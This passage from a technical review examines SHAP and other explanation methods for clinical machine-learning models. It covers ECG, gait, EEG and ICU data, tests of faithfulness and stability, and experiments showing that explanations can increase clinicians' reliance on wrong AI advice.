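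In gait analysis, cameras follow markers on the body and software calculates the angles of the joints. *Scoping Review of Machine Learning Techniques in Marker-Based Clinical Gait Analysis* (Dibbern, Krzak and colleagues, 2025) covers 105 papers found in a search that ended in July 2023. Support vector machines, which separate groups by drawing a boundary between them, were the best method in 29 papers. Long short-term memory networks, which can process the whole movement, were best in only six.

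Explanation methods were uncommon in the studies that Dibbern and colleagues reviewed. In the review's SHAP example, Kokkotis and colleagues (2022) ranked 26 gait measurements by how much they helped to distinguish healthy knees from knees with a torn or reconstructed ligament. Another team studied freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through a network. Dibbern and colleagues found no study that directly evaluated machine learning in routine clinical work.

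Explanations of gait data are easier to compare between patients than explanations of ECGs, because analysts usually rescale each stride to run from 0% to 100%. A given point then falls at a similar stage of the movement in every patient, so an explanation of "knee angle at 20% of the stride" can make sense by itself.

An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, has no regular beat or stride that could be used to divide it into segments. Neighbouring electrodes also pick up much of the same activity. Di Martino and Delmastro describe a 2021 seizure-detection network that used attention to pick out important channels and stretches of time. Its developers measured how much of the attention fell on the relevant parts of the signal. The share was higher than in other attention networks, but the best average was only about 25%. SHAP values for the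 same network might identify those parts better or worse than attention did.

### How the settings compare

Cardiology has the most studies in this area, but even there researchers rarely check the explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation of Stage B Heart Failure* (2026), a review of research on heart disease that has not yet caused symptoms, found that very few studies measured the quality of their explanations. None examined whether explanations differed between sexes or ethnic groups. Mozolewski and colleagues cite a broader review of 213 cardiology studies, in which 43% did not validate their explanations and 37% only compared them with the literature. Clinical experts took part in 11%.

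In the table, "clinicians involved" refers to judging explanations, not to labelling data.

| Data | Usual or tested model | Player | Faithfulness tested? | Clinicians involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG samples (Mozolewski and colleagues) | Convolutional and recurrent network | One lead at one time point | Not for the SHAP values | Three interviewed |
| ECG segments (He and colleagues) | Pretrained ECG network | One of six parts of the beat | No | No |
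| ECG segments (Menadjiev and colleagues) | Convolutional network | P wave, QRS complex, T wave, age, sex | Yes, with mixed results | No |
| ECG measurements (Zhou and colleagues) | Boosted trees | A voltage, duration or area | No | No |
| Wearables, including glucose monitors (Abdelaal and colleagues) | Often boosted trees or random forests | Often a sensor variable, such as heart rate | Not recorded in the review | No, but five studies tested users |
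| Gait (Dibbern and colleagues) | Support vector machine | A gait measurement | Not recorded in the review | No study of routine clinical use |
| EEG (Di Martino and Delmastro) | Convolutional network with attention | A channel or stretch of time | Only the location of attention | None reported |

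## Computational tests of faithfulness, stability and cost

Few clinical papers test the SHAP values they publish. None of the articles included in *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, a review of bone disease research, measured whether their explanations were faithful or stable. A research team can run such tests without clinicians by changing the model's inputs and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

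### Deletion tests and known answers

A common test of faithfulness is to delete some inputs and measure how much the predicted probability falls. Comprehensiveness is the fall after deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. A large fall suggests that the model relied on them. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting the lowest-ranked inputs instead. A small fall is better here, because it means that the remaining inputs are enough to sustain the prediction.

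A hypothetical model predicts a 70% risk of deterioration by starting from 15% and adding 30 percentage points for the patient's lactate, 20 for blood pressure, 4 for heart rate and 1 for temperature. Deleting an input removes its points. One explanation ranks lactate and blood pressure as the top two inputs, and another ranks lactate and temperature as the top two. The combined score in the table is comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

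| Top two inputs | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate and blood pressure | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Lactate and temperature | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.236 |
| Random pair (average of all six) | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.218 |

The second explanation correctly identifies the most important input but scores barely better than chance. A comprehensiveness of 0.31 might look good without the random ranking for comparison.

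Researchers can also create artificial data in which they decide which inputs matter, then compare each explanation with the known answer. *XAI-TRIS* did this for sixteen explanation methods on artificial images, and *EXACT* (2024) is a platform for running these comparisons on several datasets.

The known answer depends on how a test defines importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes datasets whose designers know which inputs are statistically associated with the outcome. A model may also benefit from an input that has no such association. For example, a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor may use movement only to correct a noisy pulse signal. An explanation that credits movement would then be wrong under the association definition, even though it is faithful to the model.

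### The PyHealth comparison

Fan and colleagues ran deletion tests on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a large public database from a hospital in Boston. They used PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for clinical prediction. The three tasks were predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

For each of the three tasks, the study trained three networks: StageNet, which is recurrent, a transformer, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer. This gave nine pairs of model and task. The study used six methods to explain about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task and scored each method with the formula used in the example above. Gradient-weighted attention applies only to the six pairs whose network has attention.

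| Method | Beat the random ranking | Beat KernelSHAP | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

KernelSHAP therefore picks up something real about these networks, but Integrated Gradients usually does so better.

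The evidence for which methods rank first is weaker than the evidence that KernelSHAP beats chance. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least four of six comparisons about 34% of the time, at least seven of nine about 9% of the time, and all nine only 0.2% of the time. The nine pairs share one database and three network designs, so the evidence is weaker than even these figures suggest. Counting wins also ignores the size of each win, and Fan and colleagues note that where Integrated Gradients did not come first, it was close behind.

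Gradient-weighted attention did poorly on one model, the transformer that predicted length of stay. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy, which was 24%, compared with 58% for StageAttn and 59% for StageNet. Low accuracy only partly explains the result, since a faithful method should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one.

One proposal is to add attention layers to recurrent networks to make them easier to explain. StageAttn was about as accurate as StageNet on most measures, so this may reduce accuracy only slightly. But the gain in faithfulness comes from both the explanation method and the network, and a hospital that has already bought a model usually can't add a layer to it.

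### Is KernelSHAP too slow?

Fan and colleagues call KernelSHAP and LIME "computationally infeasible" for clinical time series. They estimate that explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They found Integrated Gradients 36% faster than LIME, so it would take somewhat over 40 hours. Gradient-weighted attention would take about three hours.

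Whether 300 hours is infeasible depends on the use. Eight seconds per patient is tolerable for a doctor who wants to know why one patient's risk is high. An audit of the whole population would take one computer twelve and a half days, but several computers could share the work, or the audit could use a random sample, as Fan and colleagues did. At eight seconds each, 1,000 patients take a little over two hours.

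KernelSHAP is harder to use for continuous monitoring. In a 30-bed intensive care unit that updates all its predictions every five minutes, it would need about 235 of the 300 seconds between updates. A hospital that updated predictions for 500 patients every hour would fall behind, because the explanations would take about 65 minutes.

These times depend on the number of coalitions that KernelSHAP samples. The paper gives LIME's sample size (200 altered copies per patient) but not KernelSHAP's. Fan and colleagues reject smaller samples, which would save time but make the explanations less faithful. Grouping the inputs, as in WindowSHAP, also saves time.

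KernelSHAP was both slower and less faithful than Integrated Gradients in these tests, so a team with full access to its network has little reason to choose it. KernelSHAP is still useful when a supplier lets the hospital send data to a model and receive predictions but doesn't allow access to the gradients.

### What replaces a deleted value

Most models can't run with missing inputs, so a deletion test has to replace each deleted value with another. The choice of replacement can decide which explanation scores better. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for each mmol/L of lactate and half a point for each beat per minute of heart rate. A patient has a lactate of 4 mmol/L and a heart rate of 110 beats per minute.

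| Replacement values | Fall when lactate is deleted | Fall when heart rate is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Ward average (lactate 3, heart rate 80) | 10 points | 15 points |
| Healthy adult (lactate 1, heart rate 70) | 30 points | 20 points |

SHAP ranks heart rate first if the background data come from ward patients and lactate first if they come from healthy adults. Both rankings are correct for their background, but each will score better on a test that replaces removed values with matching ones, which are ward averages for the first and healthy values for the second. A method can therefore score higher because it replaces values in the same way as the test, which probably helped GRAIL in its first ECG test.

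Like marginal SHAP, deleting readings can produce records unlike any in the network's training data. The prediction may then change because the record is unusual, whether or not the deleted reading mattered.

One remedy is to replace deleted values with ones that fit the rest of the record, as conditional SHAP does. Another is to run the test with two kinds of deletion and report both results, as Yeo and colleagues did. A third is to retrain the network on records with the same kind of gaps, so that the test records resemble its training data.

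Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, chose retraining. They used the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive care stays to predict death in hospital, with 164 features per hour, or 3,936 cells per patient. The test has four steps:

1. Rank every cell in each patient's record with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10% of cells with the average for that feature, in both the training and the test data.
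3. Train a new network on the altered records and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.

If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as cells are removed. The table gives the area under the curve of the precision-recall score against the share of cells removed, so lower is better. The two networks are the most accurate of the five that Meng and colleagues trained. IMV-LSTM is a recurrent network with built-in attention.

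| Ranking method | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Shapley values from random orderings | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.600 | 0.470 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| Feature ablation | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.379 | 0.382 |

The two best methods are simple. Feature ablation replaces one cell in the patient's record and measures the change in the prediction. ArchDetect places one of the patient's values in an otherwise empty record and squares the change in the prediction per unit change in that value. Neither evaluates coalitions of features, but both clearly beat the Shapley-based methods. Gradient methods were hardly better than chance on a convolutional network.

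The poor result for sampled Shapley values may come from the settings. With 3,936 players, each random ordering provides only one noisy difference per cell, so a small sample of orderings gives imprecise estimates. The methods also used different reference values. ArchDetect compared each value with zero, while other methods by default used a random number between 0 and 1. The study can't separate the effect of Shapley's rule from that of these choices.

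Retraining can also give a faithful explanation a bad score. Suppose a network uses only creatinine, and urea carries the same information. A faithful explanation ranks creatinine first. When the test deletes creatinine, the retrained network learns to use urea and predicts just as well, so the explanation scores badly. The test measures which cells contain information that no other cell can supply, whereas an auditor wants to know which cells the existing network uses.

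If a method selects different cells in patients who die than in those who survive, the retrained network can also learn to predict death from the positions of the replaced values. Accuracy then stays high, and the method looks worse than it is. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since ten levels of deletion and twelve rankings require about 120 new versions of the transformer alone.

### Why the rankings differ

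Bragança (2025) judged SHAP more favourably in a doctoral thesis, *Unified Time Series Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Bragança trained boosted trees, a convolutional network, and a network with convolutional and recurrent layers to separate normal from abnormal heartbeats using 128 points of an ECG. The thesis compared SHAP with LIME and saliency maps, which here means plain gradients.

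Before any points were deleted, the boosted trees detected 85.2% of the abnormal beats among 54,452 test beats. At the lowest of three deletion levels, removing the points that SHAP ranked highest cut detection to 26.6%, while removing those that LIME ranked highest cut it only to 82.0%. At the highest level, detection fell to 14.2% with SHAP and 38.5% with LIME. For the convolutional network, removing the points that SHAP ranked highest cut detection from 90.0% to 16.8%, while using LIME or saliency maps to rank the points cut it only to about 84%.

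The results for the third model need checking. After SHAP-guided deletion, the thesis reports exactly the same beat counts for it as for the convolutional network at all three levels. Two different networks would almost never produce identical counts, so one set was probably copied from the other. The evidence for SHAP is therefore certain only for the boosted trees and at most one of the two networks.

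Bragança also retrained the models on shuffled labels. An explanation should change when the model has learned nothing useful, and SHAP's explanations changed more reliably than those of the other two methods. This test detects methods that only trace the shape of the signal, but a method that returned random numbers would also pass because its output would differ every time.

Metsch (2025), in *Advancing Explainable AI in Medicine*, developed BenchXAI, which compares explanation methods on clinical tables, images, signals and molecular data. It repeats each comparison over many random splits into training and test data, so the results don't depend on a single split. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP performed consistently well, while other methods varied widely.

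DeepLIFT's good result in BenchXAI may be consistent with the PyHealth comparison. In the latter, DeepLIFT did worse than random rankings on transformers and other networks with attention, which BenchXAI did not yet cover.

| Study | Form of SHAP | Test | Result for SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | KernelSHAP | Deletion | Better than LIME, usually worse than Integrated Gradients |
| Meng and colleagues | Sampled Shapley values, GradientSHAP, Deep SHAP | Deletion and retraining | Sampled values near chance, the other two mixed |
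| Bragança | TreeSHAP for trees, a general SHAP estimator for networks | Deletion, shuffled labels, noise | Better than LIME and plain gradients |
| Metsch | GradientSHAP, Deep SHAP | Repeated random splits | Among the consistent methods |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies tested different SHAP estimators and compared them with different methods. SHAP ranked first in Bragança, but that comparison did not include Integrated Gradients, which usually outperformed SHAP in the PyHealth tests. Meng and colleagues also showed that different SHAP estimators can perform very differently on the same network.

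The choice of measure can determine the result. *Explainability in action* compared five approaches on four tabular healthcare datasets and found that TreeSHAP had exact "score fidelity" for tree models. SHAP values add up to the prediction by construction, so an exact match only confirms the arithmetic. Splitting the same total among the inputs at random would also produce an exact match. The study's other findings are more informative. LIME's explanations were shorter but less faithful, and they changed more when the inputs changed slightly.

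### Comparing explanations with recorded deterioration

Deletion tests check whether an explanation fits the model. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, instead compared explanations with what later happened to the patients. One of their models predicted whether an adult on an Australian hospital ward would trigger a "red flag" alert within eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which measurement, such as blood pressure, pulse or oxygen saturation, set off each alert.

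*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports how often the top-ranked input, or a summary of the same vital sign, matched the first trigger for correctly predicted alerts. SHAP matched in 48% of cases for boosted trees and 69% for a neural network. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Lauritsen and colleagues also used, matched in 73%.

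The low figure for the trees came mostly from one input. Length of stay or another administrative feature ranked first in 37% of their explanations, and no such feature can trigger an alert. When the researchers excluded these cases, the match rose to 75–80% for all three combinations.

The trees may well have used length of stay. If so, SHAP was faithful, and the mismatch shows only that the model predicted deterioration from something other than its immediate trigger. The test comes closer to measuring how useful an explanation would be to a nurse who wants to know what to watch.

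A method can also achieve a high match rate without tailoring its explanations to each patient. Oxygen saturation was among the top three inputs in all four of the study's global rankings for deterioration. If it also triggered most alerts, a method that named it for every patient would score well. Comparing the match rate with that of a random ranking, or of a rule that always names the most common trigger, would show how much the individual explanations add.

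Brankovic and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment but may help researchers find faults in a model. The conclusion about treatment goes slightly beyond their test, because even explanations that matched the trigger perfectly would not show that treating it prevents deterioration.

### Disagreement between methods

The same study measured how often different explanations agree. The top input matched in 84% of deterioration cases, but the top two inputs matched in only 20% and the top three in less than 3%, regardless of order. For a second model, which predicted whether children would return to hospital within 30 days, the top input matched in 55% of cases and the top two in less than 1%.

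These figures combine disagreement between explanation methods with disagreement between models. The comparison included SHAP on boosted trees and both methods on the neural network, so some of the conflict comes from models that use different inputs. The measure is also strict, because it requires the whole set of top inputs to match. Two explanations that share two of their top three inputs count as complete disagreement, although their feature agreement (the share of top inputs in common) is two thirds.

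The 84% agreement figure is doubtful. Agreement fell to 82% when summaries of the same vital sign counted as a match, but a looser matching rule should never lower agreement. The 84% is also hard to reconcile with the share of explanations led by administrative features, which was 37% for the trees and only 2.7% for deep Taylor decomposition.

*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found even less agreement. The highest rank correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It is not very surprising that permutation importance disagrees with the other two, because it measures lost accuracy. The near-absence of agreement between SHAP and LIME is harder to explain because they are closely related, and it may reflect the settings as much as the methods.

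When two methods estimate the same quantity for the same model and background data, disagreement means that at least one is wrong, so this comparison is worth running first. Methods that estimate different quantities, such as marginal and conditional SHAP, can disagree without either being wrong. Brankovic and colleagues infer from disagreement that at least some of the explanations are wrong, which doesn't follow for such methods.

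Metsch proposed combining several explanation methods by majority vote and applied this to a large set of ECGs. The combined explanations highlighted clinically relevant features and differed between true and false alarms, which could help developers find out why a model raises false ones. Voting can remove errors peculiar to one method, but not errors that most of the methods share. Several popular methods for neural networks may share errors because they depend on gradients and a reference input.

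### Stability

An explanation can change even when the patient's data do not, either through sampling error or because the team has retrained the model.

Brankovic and colleagues trained each model five times. SHAP's global rankings changed little between runs, while those from deep Taylor decomposition were the least consistent. The signs of the SHAP values were less consistent for lower-ranked inputs. For the top-ranked input, the sign agreed 99% of the time in the deterioration data and 97% in the readmission data, but across all inputs agreement was only 58% and 41%. Many low-ranked inputs presumably have SHAP values near zero, where the sign means little, but a plot that colours every bar red or blue does not show this.

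*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* argues that an explanation is clinically trustworthy only if it stays consistent across models. Meng and colleagues similarly treat overlap between models as necessary for a correct explanation. In their data, any two models shared at least 40 of their 50 most important features. Such overlap is reassuring when the aim is to learn about the disease. It is the wrong standard for auditing a particular model, because one network can rely on creatinine and an equally accurate one on urea, and faithful explanations of the two would then differ.

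The hepatitis study also describes work by Rai and colleagues, who tested SHAP and LIME on British lung cancer records. Both methods became significantly less consistent as the outcome became rarer. This matters for hospital models because many of the events they predict are rare.

Correlated inputs make these problems worse. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods on artificial data with known answers and found that correlation between inputs affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. When correlation was high, MAPLE, which doesn't use Shapley values, beat the methods that do. Performance also fell as the number of inputs grew, especially for LIME. Clinical time series have many correlated inputs, but the simulated patients used to test DynSHAP had only four variables.

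Vital signs are correlated because they describe the same illness. On the advice of their clinical collaborator, Brankovic and colleagues chose not to compare the exact order of the top inputs, because different vital signs can point to the same route of deterioration. A doctor may respond in much the same way to "low oxygen saturation" and "high oxygen flow". Scoring such measurements as a group would remove some of the instability without hiding anything the doctor needs.

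Bragança tested stability by adding noise to the ECGs. Explanations of the network with recurrent layers changed least, and those of the boosted trees changed most. A stable explanation is desirable only if the prediction is stable too. If noise causes a model to misclassify a normal beat as abnormal, the explanation should change.

The background data can change an explanation even when the model and patient stay the same. Bragança used a background of 30,000 normal and 30,000 abnormal beats, although only 24% of the test beats were abnormal, because earlier work had found that balanced backgrounds give more useful rankings when one class is rare. But balancing also changes the base value, which is the model's average prediction over the background. Suppose this average is 10% over all patients and 45% over a background in which half of them had the outcome. For a patient with a predicted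 risk of 30%, the SHAP values add up to +20 percentage points against the first background and −15 against the second. A doctor would see mostly red bars with the first background and mostly blue bars with the second.

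## Experiments on how explanations change clinicians' decisions

A faithful explanation can still leave a doctor's decision unchanged, or make it worse. To measure an explanation's effect, researchers compare the decisions clinicians make when they see only a model's prediction with those they make when they also see an explanation. The 2018 test with five anaesthetists could not make this comparison, because the anaesthetists always saw the prediction and explanation together.

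### Acceptance, trust and accuracy

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as an attitude towards a model and reliance as the influence the model has on a person. Accepting advice is a form of reliance. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often clinicians agree with the model or switch to its answer. For numerical estimates, they often calculate the weight of advice:

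$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a doctor first puts a patient's chance of survival at 40%, the model gives 70%, and the doctor settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 10/30, or about 0.33. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

Unlike trust and acceptance, accuracy shows whether a decision was right, provided there is a correct answer. But average accuracy over all cases can hide over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. For numerical estimates, Nicolson and colleagues define over-reliance as relying on the model when its estimate was worse than the clinician's own, and under-reliance as disregarding the model when its estimate was better.

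Higher acceptance can therefore do harm. Suppose doctors make a yes-or-no diagnosis in 100 patients and would be right in 70 of them without help. One model is right in 80 patients and another in 60. Each model disagrees with the doctors on 20 patients they would have misdiagnosed. The better model also disagrees on 10 patients they would have diagnosed correctly, and the worse model on 30.

| Share of conflicting advice that doctors follow | Correct diagnoses with the better model | Correct diagnoses with the worse model |
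|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| Half | 75 | 65 |
| Four fifths | 78 | 62 |

When an explanation leads doctors to follow more of a model's advice, their accuracy rises with the better model and falls with the worse one. Over-reliance increases even with the better model. Among the 20 patients whom that model gets wrong, the doctors diagnose 5 correctly if they follow half of the conflicting advice, but only 2 if they follow four fifths.

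An explanation would help more if it made doctors selective about which advice they followed. If they followed four fifths of the conflicting advice that was right and only one fifth of the conflicting advice that was wrong, they would make 84 correct diagnoses, more than either the doctors or the model would make alone.

### Mixed results across 19 studies

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. Nineteen examined explanations, which the review defined as anything meant to explain, support or clarify the AI's advice. Of the 13 that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. These counts don't show the size of each effect,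 and a study that found no effect may have been too small to detect one.

The results for attitudes such as trust were just as mixed, with an increase in four studies, a decrease in three and no change in three. Some of the decreases were desirable, since clinicians in two studies trusted the system less when it explained wrong advice.

In two studies, explanations led clinicians to accept correct advice more often. In three, explanations made clinicians more likely to err when the advice was wrong. One study found both effects, so its explanations seem to have made advice more persuasive whether or not it was right. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers stop trying to increase trust in general and aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept advice only when they should.

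Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together. The other 40 therefore provide incomplete evidence about why some explanations fail to improve accuracy. Clinicians may have ignored the explanation or followed good and bad advice alike.

Only two of the studies took place in real clinical settings. Twenty-nine used images or video, 12 used written cases and four used ECGs. In 12 studies, the researchers controlled the advice instead of using a working AI system. This lets them choose when the advice is wrong, but it may not reproduce the mistakes of a real model.

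### Drug and fluid doses for sepsis

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to review records of patients with sepsis and choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The AI recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients. It assigns each patient to one of 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends doses for that group.

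The explanation was a plain list of the five features on which the patient came closest to the group's average, and did not use SHAP. It therefore explained why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why it recommended a particular dose for the group.

Each doctor saw 16 patients, the first four for practice. Every doctor took part in all four arms of the experiment, with different patients in each. In the baseline arm, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw either the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with the feature list. The table shows how much the average dose for the same patient differed from the baseline arm, in either direction.

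| Added information | Change in fluid (mL per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses and feature list | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant in both AI arms but not in the arm with other doctors' doses. Adding the feature list did not make the AI's advice more influential. Doctors spent about the same time on each patient in every arm, between 79 and 83 seconds, including the arm with an explanation to read.

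No one knows the correct dose for these patients, so the experiment measured how much the explanation influenced clinicians' decisions, not whether those decisions were correct. The lack of a stronger response does not necessarily mean the explanation failed, because a stronger response might not have led to better doses.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Trainees gave an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the explained advice, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations.

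They suggest several reasons why the explanation added no influence. The recommended dose alone may have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go, or the list of features may have been too basic to persuade them. Some doctors also said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. A more detailed explanation might have had a different effect.

### A made-up explanation

In an experiment in Vienna, physicians' trust in advice also did not match its influence on their decisions. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians to estimate the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients, before and after receiving advice. The physicians believed that two AI systems were advising them, but both gave the same preset probability for each patient. One also showed a chart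 of influential factors, with values that the researchers had generated at random.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). The physicians did not change their estimate in 30% of cases. But when asked at least seven months later how much they had trusted each system, they gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the one with the chart and 4 to the one without.

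Memory is a weak measure of trust after so long, and some physicians did not remember. Even so, if random numbers can receive a high trust rating, such a rating is poor evidence that an explanation is good. The experiment provides less evidence about how doctors would respond to a real SHAP plot, because they were right to disregard a meaningless chart.

### Experiments with SHAP plots

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) found that clinicians were more likely to accept advice that came with a clinical explanation than results alone or results with SHAP. Acceptance correlated with their trust, satisfaction and usability ratings.

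This is good evidence that explaining advice in clinical terms makes clinicians more likely to accept it. It does not show that their decisions improved, since accepting advice helps only when the advice is right. Clinicians can also be persuaded by a clinical explanation because it is plausible, whether or not it describes what the model used.

In a student thesis, Orlowska studied how clinicians respond to SHAP and decision-tree explanations. The model advised whether to admit covid-19 patients to hospital or discharge them. Clinicians followed 86% of the advice, although only half of it was correct, so they must have followed at least 36 of every 50 wrong recommendations (72%). This looks like over-reliance, but the figure alone does not show how much of it the explanations caused.

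*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people understand SHAP, using QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. In an earlier study, a chart of feature weights had not made general practitioners trust or use the model more, perhaps because they found the chart hard to understand.

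Rago and colleagues compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method that changes one of the patient's values to that of a healthy 40-year-old and measures how far the predicted risk falls. The SHAP explanations used the same healthy reference and were shown as bar charts, while the Occlusion-1 explanations were shown as bar charts or text.

In one example, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion and difficulty swallowing has a 31.9% predicted risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer. Occlusion-1 attributes 30.8 percentage points of this risk to difficulty swallowing, so without that symptom the predicted risk would be about 1.1%. This is easier to put into words than a SHAP value. But the six contributions shown add up to 108 points, more than three times the predicted risk. The findings increase one another's effect on the risk, and Occlusion-1 counts the shared effect several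 times, whereas SHAP does not.

The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. When shown four explanations, 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature in at least three. They did much worse at choosing the correct description of what a feature's percentage meant from four options. The estimated chance of a correct answer was between 24% and 39%, depending on the group and method, compared with 25% for guessing. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than chance.

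Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of SHAP at around 6 out of 10. They rated their understanding of Occlusion-1 about half a point higher and their trust in it about 0.4 points higher. The format seems to explain part of this preference. In both groups, perceived understanding was clearly higher for Occlusion-1 than for the SHAP charts when Occlusion-1 appeared as text, but not when it appeared as a chart. Rago and colleagues did not test a text version of SHAP because they saw no way to write one that was both accurate and easy to follow, so the two methods still have not been fairly compared as text.

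This study showed most clearly that people can find the longest bar in a SHAP chart without knowing what its length means. The participants did not make clinical decisions, but a doctor could similarly misread a bar's length as how much the risk would fall if the clinical finding it represents went away.

### When the advice is wrong

If explanations protect against bad advice, they should help most when they expose an obvious fault in the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. They randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without heat maps, and asked them to diagnose nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models.

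Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with heat maps. It fell 11.3 points when the predictions were biased, and the heat maps did not prevent the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians did not use this visible evidence of a fault to reject the advice.

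Nagendran and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of antidepressant choice, in which explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by intentionally poor recommendations. The failure is therefore not limited to heat maps or images.

Xu, Hu and colleagues measured the effects of right and wrong AI advice separately in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026). They asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with and without AI. The AI was right about ten of the photographs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

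| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that raised accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. Text explanations had the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, but only because the AI was right so often. If people responded the same way to a model that was right half the time, text explanations would lower accuracy by about 3.9 points and the prediction alone by 3.0.

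Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong AI advice hardly changed their accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the physicians' expertise, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since their first answer without AI was correct only 11.5% of the time.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they answered correctly only when the AI was right. The measure is imperfect, because someone who ignored the AI but didn't recognise the diseases it got wrong would also count as deferential. Jackson and colleagues also found two studies in which experts were less likely than other clinicians to follow wrong advice.

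In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology article about the dermatology research, Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation. Physicians' accuracy rose most in that group, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for those who saw text, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268). The results give no reason to add text for physicians, but they do not show that it made them worse.

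### The same explanation, different clinicians

Averages can also hide opposite reactions to the same display. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the length of pregnancy from ultrasound images. The participants worked first without AI, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation combined heat maps with prototypes, which are parts of images the model saw in training.

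The model's estimate reduced the participants' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, but this change was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed because the explanations always came last. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days. In the final stage, participants more often lost accuracy by ignoring good advice (under-reliance) than by following bad advice (over-reliance).

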